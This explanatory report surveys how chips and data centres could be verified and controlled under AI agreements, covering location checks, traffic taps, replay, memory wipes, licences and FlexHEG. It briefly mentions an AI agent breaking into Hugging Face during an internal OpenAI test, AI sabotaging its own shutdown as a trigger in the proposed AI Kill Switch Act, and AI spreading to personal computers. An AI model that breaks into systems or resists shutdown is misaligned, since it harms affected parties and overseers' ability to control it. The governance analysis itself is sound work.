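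On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, but promised to continue its own visits to customers' sites. The announcement came a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions from Congress about China's access to its chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the announcement reversed the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

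The deployment covers more than 100,000 chips, which is far beyond a laboratory demonstration but small compared with the problem. By the estimate above, smugglers moved more than four times as many chips in two years. If each of the 100,000 were as fast as two and a half H100s, they would make up about half a percent of the world's AI compute. Nvidia has not said how many of the chips turned out to be in the wrong place, how often the software raised a false alarm, or whether anyone independent has tried to deceive it. The deployment therefore shows that customers can run the software on a large scale, but it provides little evidence of how well the software catches smugglers, since the customers who have installed it so far did so voluntarily.

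The new requirement should reach less willing customers, but it covers only neoclouds. It would miss a university, or a shell company that claims to run its own data centre. Nvidia would have to extend the rule to every foreign buyer, or at least to resellers' customers, to cover the routes in the prosecuted cases. Some buyers would accept that. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, who would gladly install the software if it helped customers get approval. He also worried that the wider controls were "vilifying an entire region" and delaying honest customers.

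An agreement between the United States and China would need a more independent system. Fleet Intelligence relies on an American company to make the keys and software, and China would have little reason to trust either. It also does not cover chips from other manufacturers. No American company holds the keys to Huawei's chips, and American officials estimated that Huawei could make up to 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025.

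### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia's requirement is a company policy, which the company can change. The Chip Security Act would put location checks into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, co-sponsored the House version. The bill would require exporters to secure advanced AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. Companies would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere other than its declared location, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*.

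The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to Commerce. The options include timing checks, inspections and attestations, in which a company declares where its chips are. Smugglers have already faked other documents, so if Commerce accepted attestations alone, the law could add paperwork but provide little evidence of where chips are.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds a similar weakness in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version allows "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for a visit. The criticism is fair, particularly after the allegations about dummy servers. A signed reply would make that trick harder, because an empty server has no key to sign with.

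The committee's version of the bill also gives the Commerce Department a year to introduce the requirement, up from 180 days in the original. At recent growth rates, the industry would add more AI compute in that year than exists worldwide now. Exporters could ship many of the new chips before the rule applied, though a software update might add location checks to some of them later.

In November 2026 Congress was considering adding the act and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Negotiators expected to publish the final text in December.

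The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the technical requirements with them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. Foster sponsors the bill, so his memory of a private conversation is weak evidence on its own. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that location software was "technically feasible to develop", and points to working prototypes on H100 chips. Nvidia has since released such software.

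Chip-location checks are therefore better described as untested than infeasible, at least when they only need to identify the country. Engineers have shown that they can time replies from cooperative customers, but no public trial has tested a large system against people trying to beat it. Such a trial would cost little compared with the value of the chips at stake, and Commerce could run one in the year before the deadline.

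Opponents also worry about trade. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asks whether foreign buyers would keep trusting American technology that reports its location. Supporters answer that the companies, not the government, would hold the data, and that the bill does not require a remote off switch. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

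### Who uses the chip, and for what

Verifying a chip's location does not show who is using it. The Select Committee cites reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. It also cites a report that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. Neither company needed smuggled chips, and the chips could pass every location check because they were where their owners said they were.

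A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so ByteDance's share would be roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a hundred times the licensing threshold for such rentals in the November 2026 export rule. Under the rule, the government should learn of an arrangement this large, as long as the data centre's operator knows and reports who its customer really is.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues against tracking mainly on the grounds that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with links to China. The article also argues that nobody can track chips in real time at scale. That looks doubtful now that Nvidia's software covers more than 100,000 of them, but the point about users holds however good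 tracking becomes.

Nvidia has reportedly started to collect some of the missing information. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that neoclouds must name their customers, and say how much capacity each one needs, before Nvidia allocates any chips to them. Nvidia declined to comment. An investigator with both location records and customer lists could notice that a small company with no known AI business was renting 10,000 chips. But the shell companies that pose as buyers of chips could pose as renters just as easily. Checking them requires bank records, ownership records and sometimes an informant, because timing a signal only helps locate the chips.

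Location checks also don't show what a chip is computing. Supporters of the Chip Security Act say this protects customers' models and data, and for export control it probably is an advantage. But a limit on training depends most on the information that is missing. A large cluster declared under the draft treaty could be lawfully running existing models for the public or secretly training a forbidden one. Its location, owner and even registered customer could be the same in both cases.

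## What laboratory tests show about checking a data centre's work

To tell a lawful cluster from one secretly training a forbidden model, a verifier needs evidence of what the chips compute. Researchers call this workload verification, and it is much less mature than location checking. The evidence for it consists of designs, cost calculations and tests on a handful of chips. The best evidence of what a data centre is doing would be its models, training data and users' requests, but its owner has strong reasons to keep these secret. Location checks mostly avoid this conflict.

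### An early plan for training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, proposed a way to check training runs without requiring developers to hand over their models. Software built into each chip would interrupt it at random moments, about once every ten days, and record a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. For every fingerprint, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to it. Shavit thought it plausible that nobody could invent a false transcript that matches the fingerprint, because the fingerprint depends on the data and settings of the real run.

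Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for serial numbers, fingerprints and signs of tampering. They would need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Shavit calculated that if an owner of 100,000 H100s used some of them for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors who examined 771 chips a year would have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. Strictly, this holds only for runs that go on to twice the limit. A run as small as GPT-3's, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, occupies far fewer chips, so inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 a year.

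Shavit assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections rises with the world's computing power and falls with the size of the run to be caught. With today's stock of around 50 million H100-equivalents and the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same formula gives about 3.8 million inspections a year, which would take 3,800 inspectors.

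Shavit presented the plan as a list of problems to solve, and some remain unsolved. AI chips also run other heavy computations, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish these from AI training. Repeating a whole run to check a transcript would be impractical for a verifier, because it would take as much computation as the original.

### Fingerprints, samples and a sealed room

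More recent designs collect evidence from a data centre's cables instead of its chips, and repeat only small pieces of the work. The most complete is in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft treaty also originated. Cankaya wants a system that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%.

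The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can calculate the number again, but nobody can work back from the number to the data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different number. The system would work like this:

1. Network taps copy all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of chips, and calculate hashes of it. They send the verifier only the hashes.
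2. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover an identical copy of what the verifier receives. The prover recalculates the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving the building.
3. The prover stores the traffic itself, with a record of what the chips were doing at the time.
4. Some time later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks the prover to account for them.
5. The prover feeds the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre. It contains at least three separate sets of computers, trusted respectively by the prover, the verifier and a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation (this is the replay) and applies the agreed tests, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
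6. If the sets of computers agree, they release an answer in a form that both sides have approved beforehand. When nothing is wrong, the answer might be only a list of the hashes they checked.

The prover cannot tailor the data to the question, because the verifier already has the hashes before choosing which to check. The verifier learns only the answer and never sees the data.

If the prover cannot produce the data for a hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the replay gives a different result, the prover may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, and somebody has to investigate. If the computers in the sealed room get different results, they release nothing, and that also starts an investigation.

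In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computers, so the two sides don't need a chip they both trust. The parts that both must inspect are simple optical components, such as the splitter, in which two strands of glass touch. An earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), assumed that partial replay would require a data centre that everyone trusts, and called that "a tall order". Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

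### How much a small sample can establish

Replay is affordable because a random sample can be tiny. If a fraction *p* of the prover's records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a verifier needs no more checks for a billion records than for a million.

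| Records checked | Chance of catching a prover who falsifies 1% | Chance of catching a prover who falsifies 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.995% |

If the verifier checks one computation in every 1,000, a prover who commits 3,000 violations has only a 5% chance of avoiding detection entirely. For a government that wants to cheat while appearing compliant, being caught once may be enough to ruin the plan.

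The chance of detecting false records also grows with repeated checks. If a prover falsifies only 0.01% of its records and the verifier checks 3,000 a day, the verifier has a 26% chance of catching it on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days.

But the sample limits only the share of false records, and in a large data centre a small share can be a large number of records. In one of Cankaya's examples, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is 17 million requests. The parties to an agreement would have to establish how much harm 17 million forbidden computations could do, and limit the size of each one. The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a false record. If checks recognise only half of the false records, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

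### Where to put the taps, and what they would cost

A tap closer to the chips reveals more about each chip but has to handle far more data. Baker and colleagues judge that tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult, because these carry terabytes per second. Links between servers are easier to tap because they carry around a tenth of that or less and use more open designs.

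Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimated the cost at different places in a data centre.

| Place | What passes through it | Estimated cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Outer edge | Users' requests, answers, operators' commands | Under 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Models and training data that the chips load, copies they save | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between groups of chips | Intermediate results that chips exchange, especially in training | 0.2–1.5%, for random samples only |

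Tapping the edge is cheap because text takes up little space. Cankaya calculates that 256 chips serving customers would send out less than one gigabit per second, and 200,000 chips about 600 gigabits. Even with a hundred times that traffic, the parts for the taps would cost $885,000, while a data centre of this size costs about $9.3 billion. These estimates are based on published prices and specifications and cover only equipment, not the guards, the sealed room or the staff. Copper cables inside racks are harder to tap because glass splitters do not work on them, and Cankaya expects any solution to take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

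Some of the equipment already exists. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, because regulators require a complete record of trading. A treaty would need devices that two hostile governments could rely on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for one that also removes places in the traffic where the party being checked could hide information. The researchers have not built it, but they expect that a small team could do so in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Other groups have built faster versions of some of the parts. Guards and sensors would also have to establish that data had no other route out of the building.

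### Repeating a computation exactly

Replay works best if the same computation always gives the same result, down to the last digit. AI chips have a reputation for giving slightly different results each time, because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip does a huge number of such additions and may change their order when it handles a different number of requests together.

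If replay accepts near matches, a prover could hide information in the permitted differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about a tenth of a bit per token, or up to 40 megabits per second for a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips. They consider this by far the largest leak remaining in their design.

Tests in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) suggest that the leak can be closed for inference. Cankaya ran models repeatedly on rented Nvidia chips with unmodified software. The results were identical in every bit as long as five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the model and its number format, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests handled together. Only the number of requests normally changes from moment to moment, and the prover can record it as a single number.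 The exceptions were a few models with heavily compressed weights, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so a verifier would not need the same hardware as the prover. For Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the program reproduced the main calculations of four types of Nvidia chip. In one test it matched 71 million intermediate values exactly. It does not yet cover models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as most frontier models do. Several such models gave identical results in the repeated runs on real chips.

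The slowdown also looks manageable. Earlier software from Thinking Machines Lab, which made results independent of the number of requests, reduced output by about 20%. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from similar software for its V4 model. Cankaya's approach requires no change to the prover's software, only the extra record.

The replay would need little hardware. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya calculates that about three server processors could repeat 3,200 typical requests a day. Imitating another chip's rounding would take at least ten times as many processors. Thirty processors are still negligible next to a large data centre, though very long texts and more checks could raise the number into the thousands.

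### Limiting the links between racks

A simpler method limits the amount of traffic between groups of chips, regardless of its content. When a developer trains a large model, many groups of chips each work on part of the data and must keep exchanging updates to the model. During inference, each group can process its own customers' requests without communicating with the others. A slow link between groups therefore hinders training much more than inference.

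At 10 megabytes per second, sending one update of a trillion-parameter model takes about 28 hours if each parameter is one byte (10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds). A training run normally exchanges an update every few seconds and needs many thousands of them.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI, tested the idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They connected two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, with a 100-gigabit link. They trained two language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters, ran models that produced text, images and five-second videos, and measured the traffic between the machines.

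| Job | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| Training with an exchange only every 500 steps | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

Generating video needed less communication than generating images because each clip took so long to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second, and all the inference jobs stayed within it once the model had loaded. The standard training run moved more than 10 terabytes. Moving that much data at the proposed limit would take almost four months.

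The training with rare exchanges used DiLoCo, a published method for training on computers with slow connections. DiLoCo cut total traffic to about 100 gigabytes, a hundredth of the standard amount, but its bursts of traffic were still easy to distinguish from inference. If the same cap were enforced as a hard limit, it would slow DiLoCo far less than standard training. Further progress with such methods would make the limit even less effective.

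The experiment used four chips that are two generations old, so its numbers would not apply directly to a modern rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that 72 current chips serving a large model might send 1.4 megabytes per second even at two bytes per token, which exceeds the limit that suited their own machines. Internet services usually wrap each token in about 250 bytes of formatting, which would raise the rack's output to 180 megabytes per second. Companies could add the formatting after the answers cross the slow link, but they would have to rearrange their software to do so.

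Loading a model causes a similar problem. A trillion-parameter model would take the same 28 hours to load into a rack at 10 megabytes per second. The two researchers suggest allowing occasional bursts, or sending each model through a computer that the verifier trusts, which would check it and then pass it on at full speed.

Their monitor was ordinary software running on the machines it measured, so a real prover would have controlled its readings. They call this version trivially easy to falsify. Amodo Design, a British engineering company, has separately built a prototype that limits traffic with dedicated network hardware, which is closer to what a treaty would need.

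Reinforcement learning is the most important part that remains untested. It consists largely of inference, with some conventional training, so a limit designed around conventional training might hardly affect it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns more broadly that the technical difference between training and inference may fade. If it does, a verifier could no longer rely on the amount of traffic and would have to examine what the chips computed.

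### Wiping memory

Even behind a slow link, a rack could gradually build up a changed model. A verifier could prevent this by having the prover erase the rack's memory at intervals and reload only approved models. To prove the erasure, the prover fills the memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A prover who answers correctly must have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

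Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a first trial on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. The method overwrote an attached disk and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory. The company then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could calculate the numbers used for overwriting, and how fast it could write them to disk. Filling a one-terabyte disk took about 1 hour 35 minutes, because the disk's write speed fell sharply after the first 12 gigabytes.

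Scaling this up to an Nvidia GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk space gives a wiping time of about 24 hours. This is a calculated figure, because nobody wiped a whole rack, and writing to several disks at once might shorten the time. Amodo Design calculates that wiping one GB200 server without disks would take 43 minutes, so data centres could keep the disks outside the racks that need wiping.

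Wiping a rack's memory in 43 minutes may still be too slow. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on inference checks, argues that memory wipes could reliably slow training by a substantial amount only if they happened every few minutes. Its author knew of no prototype that could wipe memory that often, or that met the equivalent standard for two other kinds of check. For now, memory wipes are therefore more useful in combination with slow links and replay.

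### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof mathematically proves a statement without revealing the data behind it. A prover could use one to show that an answer came from an approved model without disclosing the model or the question. This would remove the most sensitive part of Cankaya's design, which is the verifier's need for computers inside the data centre to handle confidential data.

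The drawback is that each proof is slow to produce. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass takes about a third of a second if the chip runs at half its peak speed, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long.

With sampling, even this appears to need only a small share of a company's chips. In Cankaya's system overview, a company with 200,000 chips sets aside 100 of them, or 0.05%, to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. Cankaya calculates that the same assurance for a model a hundred times larger would take 1,000 chips.

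That last step extrapolates well beyond any model that zkLLM has proved. Cankaya puts a typical request at about 6,000 tokens, roughly three times the length in the test, so proving a real one would probably take more computation. The proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded decimals, and nobody has yet shown that a proof can reproduce a chip's rounding with a reasonable amount of computation. Most current proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, which companies often keep secret. Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice until they improve.

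### Secrets, software and false alarms

Replay requires a company to let its rival's computers process its models and its customers' conversations, even if only in a sealed room. Cankaya accepts that practically no leak to the verifier is tolerable, and that even a few bits could matter. The room would therefore be small, perhaps three racks, so that the prover can guard it far more strictly than a whole data centre. The prover also sees everything that leaves the room and can compare it with the result from its own computers. Deliberate malfunctions could still reveal one bit at a time, so the two sides would have to agree on how many malfunctions are acceptable.

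Checking also affects users' privacy, because the prover has to keep the traffic for as long as the agreement requires, including conversations that a company might otherwise delete. At the estimated 600 gigabits per second, a data centre with 200,000 chips would store about 6.5 petabytes a day, most of it formatting. Cankaya considers the storage feasible but notes that the law on keeping such data varies. An agreement could reduce the intrusion by having the verifier ask simpler questions. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, looks for a property that inference has and frontier training lacks, so that a verifier can rule out training without learning anything confidential. The paper argues that its checks would work even against jobs designed to pass them, but this needs to be tested.

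Another objection, from a reader of the system overview, was that exact replay requires every software component to behave identically, from the mathematical libraries to the code that loads the data, and that any update could break it. If monitored computers were slow and awkward to use, companies would move serious work elsewhere. Cankaya replied that inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions and that anyone can test this. The reader conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before.

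Training is the weaker case, since Cankaya did not test it and some common training software adds numbers in order of arrival, so results can vary between runs. DeepSeek uses repeatable alternatives. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for fine-tuning that saves the training state at intervals and commits to hashes of it, so a customer can choose one stretch of the work and have it repeated. The system relies on a protected area inside a processor, which a rival state might not trust. Cankaya would start with inference and depend on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. That is a serious gap for a treaty meant mainly to stop training, although a verifier could still confirm that chips declared for inference are doing inference.

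The hardest objection to answer is about false alarms. A mismatch might come from cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software, and nothing in the mismatch shows which. If inspectors treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they get used to dismissing alarms, they will dismiss real ones too. Cankaya proposes that both sides test the system to learn which faults are common, then agree on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or cheating. The draft does not specify those steps.

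Critics replied that no procedure can make up for a detector that is often wrong. This is mostly a problem for checks that require judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI systems in the sealed room could read samples of the work and decide whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud. If they screened a million samples a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, investigators would face 100 false alarms daily. There is a definite answer to whether a model is on an approved list, and exact replay should produce far fewer errors. Inspectors under a first agreement would therefore do better to check which model ran than what people used it for.

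### Attacking a complete system

Researchers have tested most of these methods separately and on cooperative computers. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a status review by Amodo Design that found good progress on the algorithms but rated the security of replay computers, the installation of taps, and physical security as behind schedule. Nobody had begun to test replay against a determined attacker.

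Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, plans to install a combined system at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The first version will cover two servers with eight H100s each. It will check where the computing happens, what the chips are doing and which model they have loaded. At first, it will do this using functions built into the hardware and measurements of power and network traffic. The company also wants to develop replay for similar tests. The institute will choose the attacks without showing Lucid its plan, and the results will be published even if the system fails.

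The project will take 18 months. Lucid says the result will not be ready for a treaty, since nobody knows how to extend such a system from two servers to 100,000 chips. The company expects the hardest part to be the number of devices on the cables and proving that each one is installed correctly.

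## What chip designs show about limiting or stopping computation

Once a verifier has found a forbidden training run, a government could order the operator to stop it, refuse the company more computing power, or cut off the building. Researchers have also designed chips that stop working unless an outsider gives permission, which would give a government or treaty body some control even if the owner refuses to cooperate. The table lists these measures from lightest to heaviest. Its times are rough because hardly anyone has tried such measures on a large AI data centre.

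| Means | Who acts | How fast | What must already be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | A government agency, then the company's staff | Hours or days, if the company obeys | A law and a working way to shut down the model |
| Refusing cloud service or new chips | Cloud companies and exporters, under government rules | At once for rented chips; no effect on chips already delivered | Licensing rules and knowledge of who the customer is |
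| Cutting power or network | Site staff, a utility or the police | Minutes, once someone controls the switch | The site's location, legal authority, backups for essential services |
| Expiring chip licence | Whoever signs renewals, by declining to sign | When the current licence runs out | Chips that check licences and a reliable renewal service |
| Remote halt | One or several holders of secret keys | Seconds or minutes, if the chip is connected | Chips that obey the command and rules for giving it |

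### Orders, refusals and power cuts

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to keep a working way to stop a model's inference, cut off its users or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after certain incidents, such as an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model down or moving customers to an earlier version.

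The order would stay in force while the company objected. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the department did not answer in five days, that would count as a refusal. A company that disobeyed could be fined $20 million a day. The law would apply only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so 25 days of fines would equal a year of that revenue for the smallest of them but only a small part of it for the largest developers.

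The bill covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders, and incidents outside structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the platform Hugging Face. But that breach began during an internal OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. Stopping the training of a new model would require a different law. In late November the bill was still in committee.

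Cloud companies can suspend a customer's account almost immediately, and they routinely do. The customer may then find another provider abroad, and suspension doesn't affect chips the customer owns. Refusing to sell new chips works more slowly. If the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, a buyer that gets no new chips loses about three-fifths of its share in the first year. This weakens a competitor over time but doesn't interrupt a training run already under way.

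Cutting the power interrupts computation. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it technically fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centres. A utility that cut the supply from outside would also have to deal with the site's batteries and generators. Cutting only the network connection would stop users from reaching the model, but training inside the building could continue. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread to personal computers. They list switching off parts of the electrical grid as one idea for further research, but this would harm many people who had nothing to do with the AI.

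### Licences that expire

All these measures depend on a company that obeys or a building that the authorities can reach. An expiring licence puts the control in the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one detailed design, which would work roughly like this:

1. The chip has an allowance, which is the amount of computing it may do before it needs a new licence. Every operation uses up some of it.
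2. When the allowance runs low, the chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority is satisfied, it signs a licence that contains the number. The owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the number is different each time.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in its circuits, and adds to the allowance.
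5. If no licence arrives, the allowance reaches zero and the chip stops working.

The design spreads this function over thousands of small blocks, each controlling a circuit the chip needs. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

The length of a licence determines how long chips can keep running after the authority decides not to renew it. The cluster of 20,000 chips in the earlier example performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. With a 30-day licence, it could perform another 2 × 10²⁵ operations after that decision, enough to finish a run above the EU's threshold. With a one-day licence, it could perform about 7 × 10²³, which is below the draft treaty's ceiling. But short licences make honest owners depend on the licensing service, and a failure lasting more than a day would stop their chips too.

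In another scheme, from the American research organisation RAND, a chip without a valid licence would slow to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence. But a slowdown to 1% would not halt a large owner's computing, since the same 20,000 chips would still reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's ceiling, in less than five months.

With a remote halt, the authority sends a command and the chip stops. This is faster than waiting for a licence to expire, but an owner can avoid it by disconnecting the chip from the network. An expiring licence still works on a disconnected chip, because the chip stops unless it receives a renewal. A variant called region locking would add a penalty to location verification by disabling any chip that could not prove where it was.

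### FlexHEG

A chip licence alone cannot distinguish permitted from forbidden work. The most ambitious proposal for doing so is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) developed for the British research agency ARIA in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. FlexHEG adds a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and seals both in an enclosure.

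1. The guarantee processor observes what the AI chip does. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through it, so it doesn't have to rely on the chip's own reports.
2. It compares the work with a set of rules, for example a limit on the total FLOP in a training run. The processors on different chips exchange encrypted records, so that they can add up a job that uses thousands of chips.
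3. If the work complies, the processor signs a certificate to confirm this. The owner can show the certificate to a verifier without revealing the model or its training data.
4. If the work breaks a rule, the processor can block it without damaging the chip.
5. The enclosure protects the processor and chip from tampering. Depending on the version, a break-in leaves marks that an inspector can find, or makes the device erase its secret keys and disable the chip permanently.
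6. The processor accepts new rules only if the parties named in advance have signed them.

The choice of enclosure depends on whether the system is for monitoring or for control. An enclosure that shows marks of tampering is enough to deter a country that wants to cheat in secret, because inspectors would find the marks. It does not deter a country that has decided to leave the agreement openly, so in that case Petrie and Aarne would have the chip disable itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends evidence of tampering as the general standard, since no chip can resist a well-equipped state indefinitely. That standard seems right for verifying an agreement, but it would not be enough to enforce one against a country that no longer cares about being caught.

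Some parts of this exist. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest American security rating for sealed enclosures, and nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers did break an older IBM device. These enclosures protect small cryptographic processors. An enclosure for an AI chip would have to let out far more heat. An early FlexHEG prototype measures only a chip's power use, which is far from checking what the chip computes.

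Governments would also have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne propose to publish its design and scan randomly chosen chips to check that they match it. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and use the result that most of them agree on. Petrie and Aarne would like the whole system to raise costs by no more than 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, and guess that 5% would be acceptable if the law required it. For the $9.3 billion data centre in Cankaya's estimates, 1–2% would be $93–186 million.

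### New chips or additions to old ones

Building FlexHEG into new chips is the most secure option, because attackers find it harder to interfere with signals that never leave the chip, but it is also the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs. It would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If work had started when the report came out in April 2025, older chips would have stopped mattering around the start of 2029 at the earliest. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for this decade.

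Engineers could instead retrofit the processor to existing servers. They could, for example, replace the network card, which handles traffic between a server and the rest of the cluster. Some operators already swap this card for their own. Scher and Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a team could probably design and test one retrofitted version in less than two years. Installation would take longer. An owner could also separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one, so a retrofit depends more on a good enclosure and on knowing where the server has been.

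A firmware update would probably be faster than either. Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components, and many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A manufacturer could use an update to make existing chips require regular licence renewals. Auditors would release the next licence only after seeing evidence that the chips had been used within the rules. This approach requires no new parts, but it relies on security features that manufacturers designed mainly for ordinary commercial use, and someone with physical access and enough skill may get around them. It could suit domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide large-scale tampering with its chips.

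### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published in April 2026, includes these designs in a list of 20 mechanisms. Some, such as export controls and inspections, are not part of a chip. The paper's four-tier readiness scale is adapted from one that engineers use for new technology.

| Tier | Meaning | Mechanisms | Examples that limit or stop computing |
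|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | 8 | Refusing cloud service, export controls |
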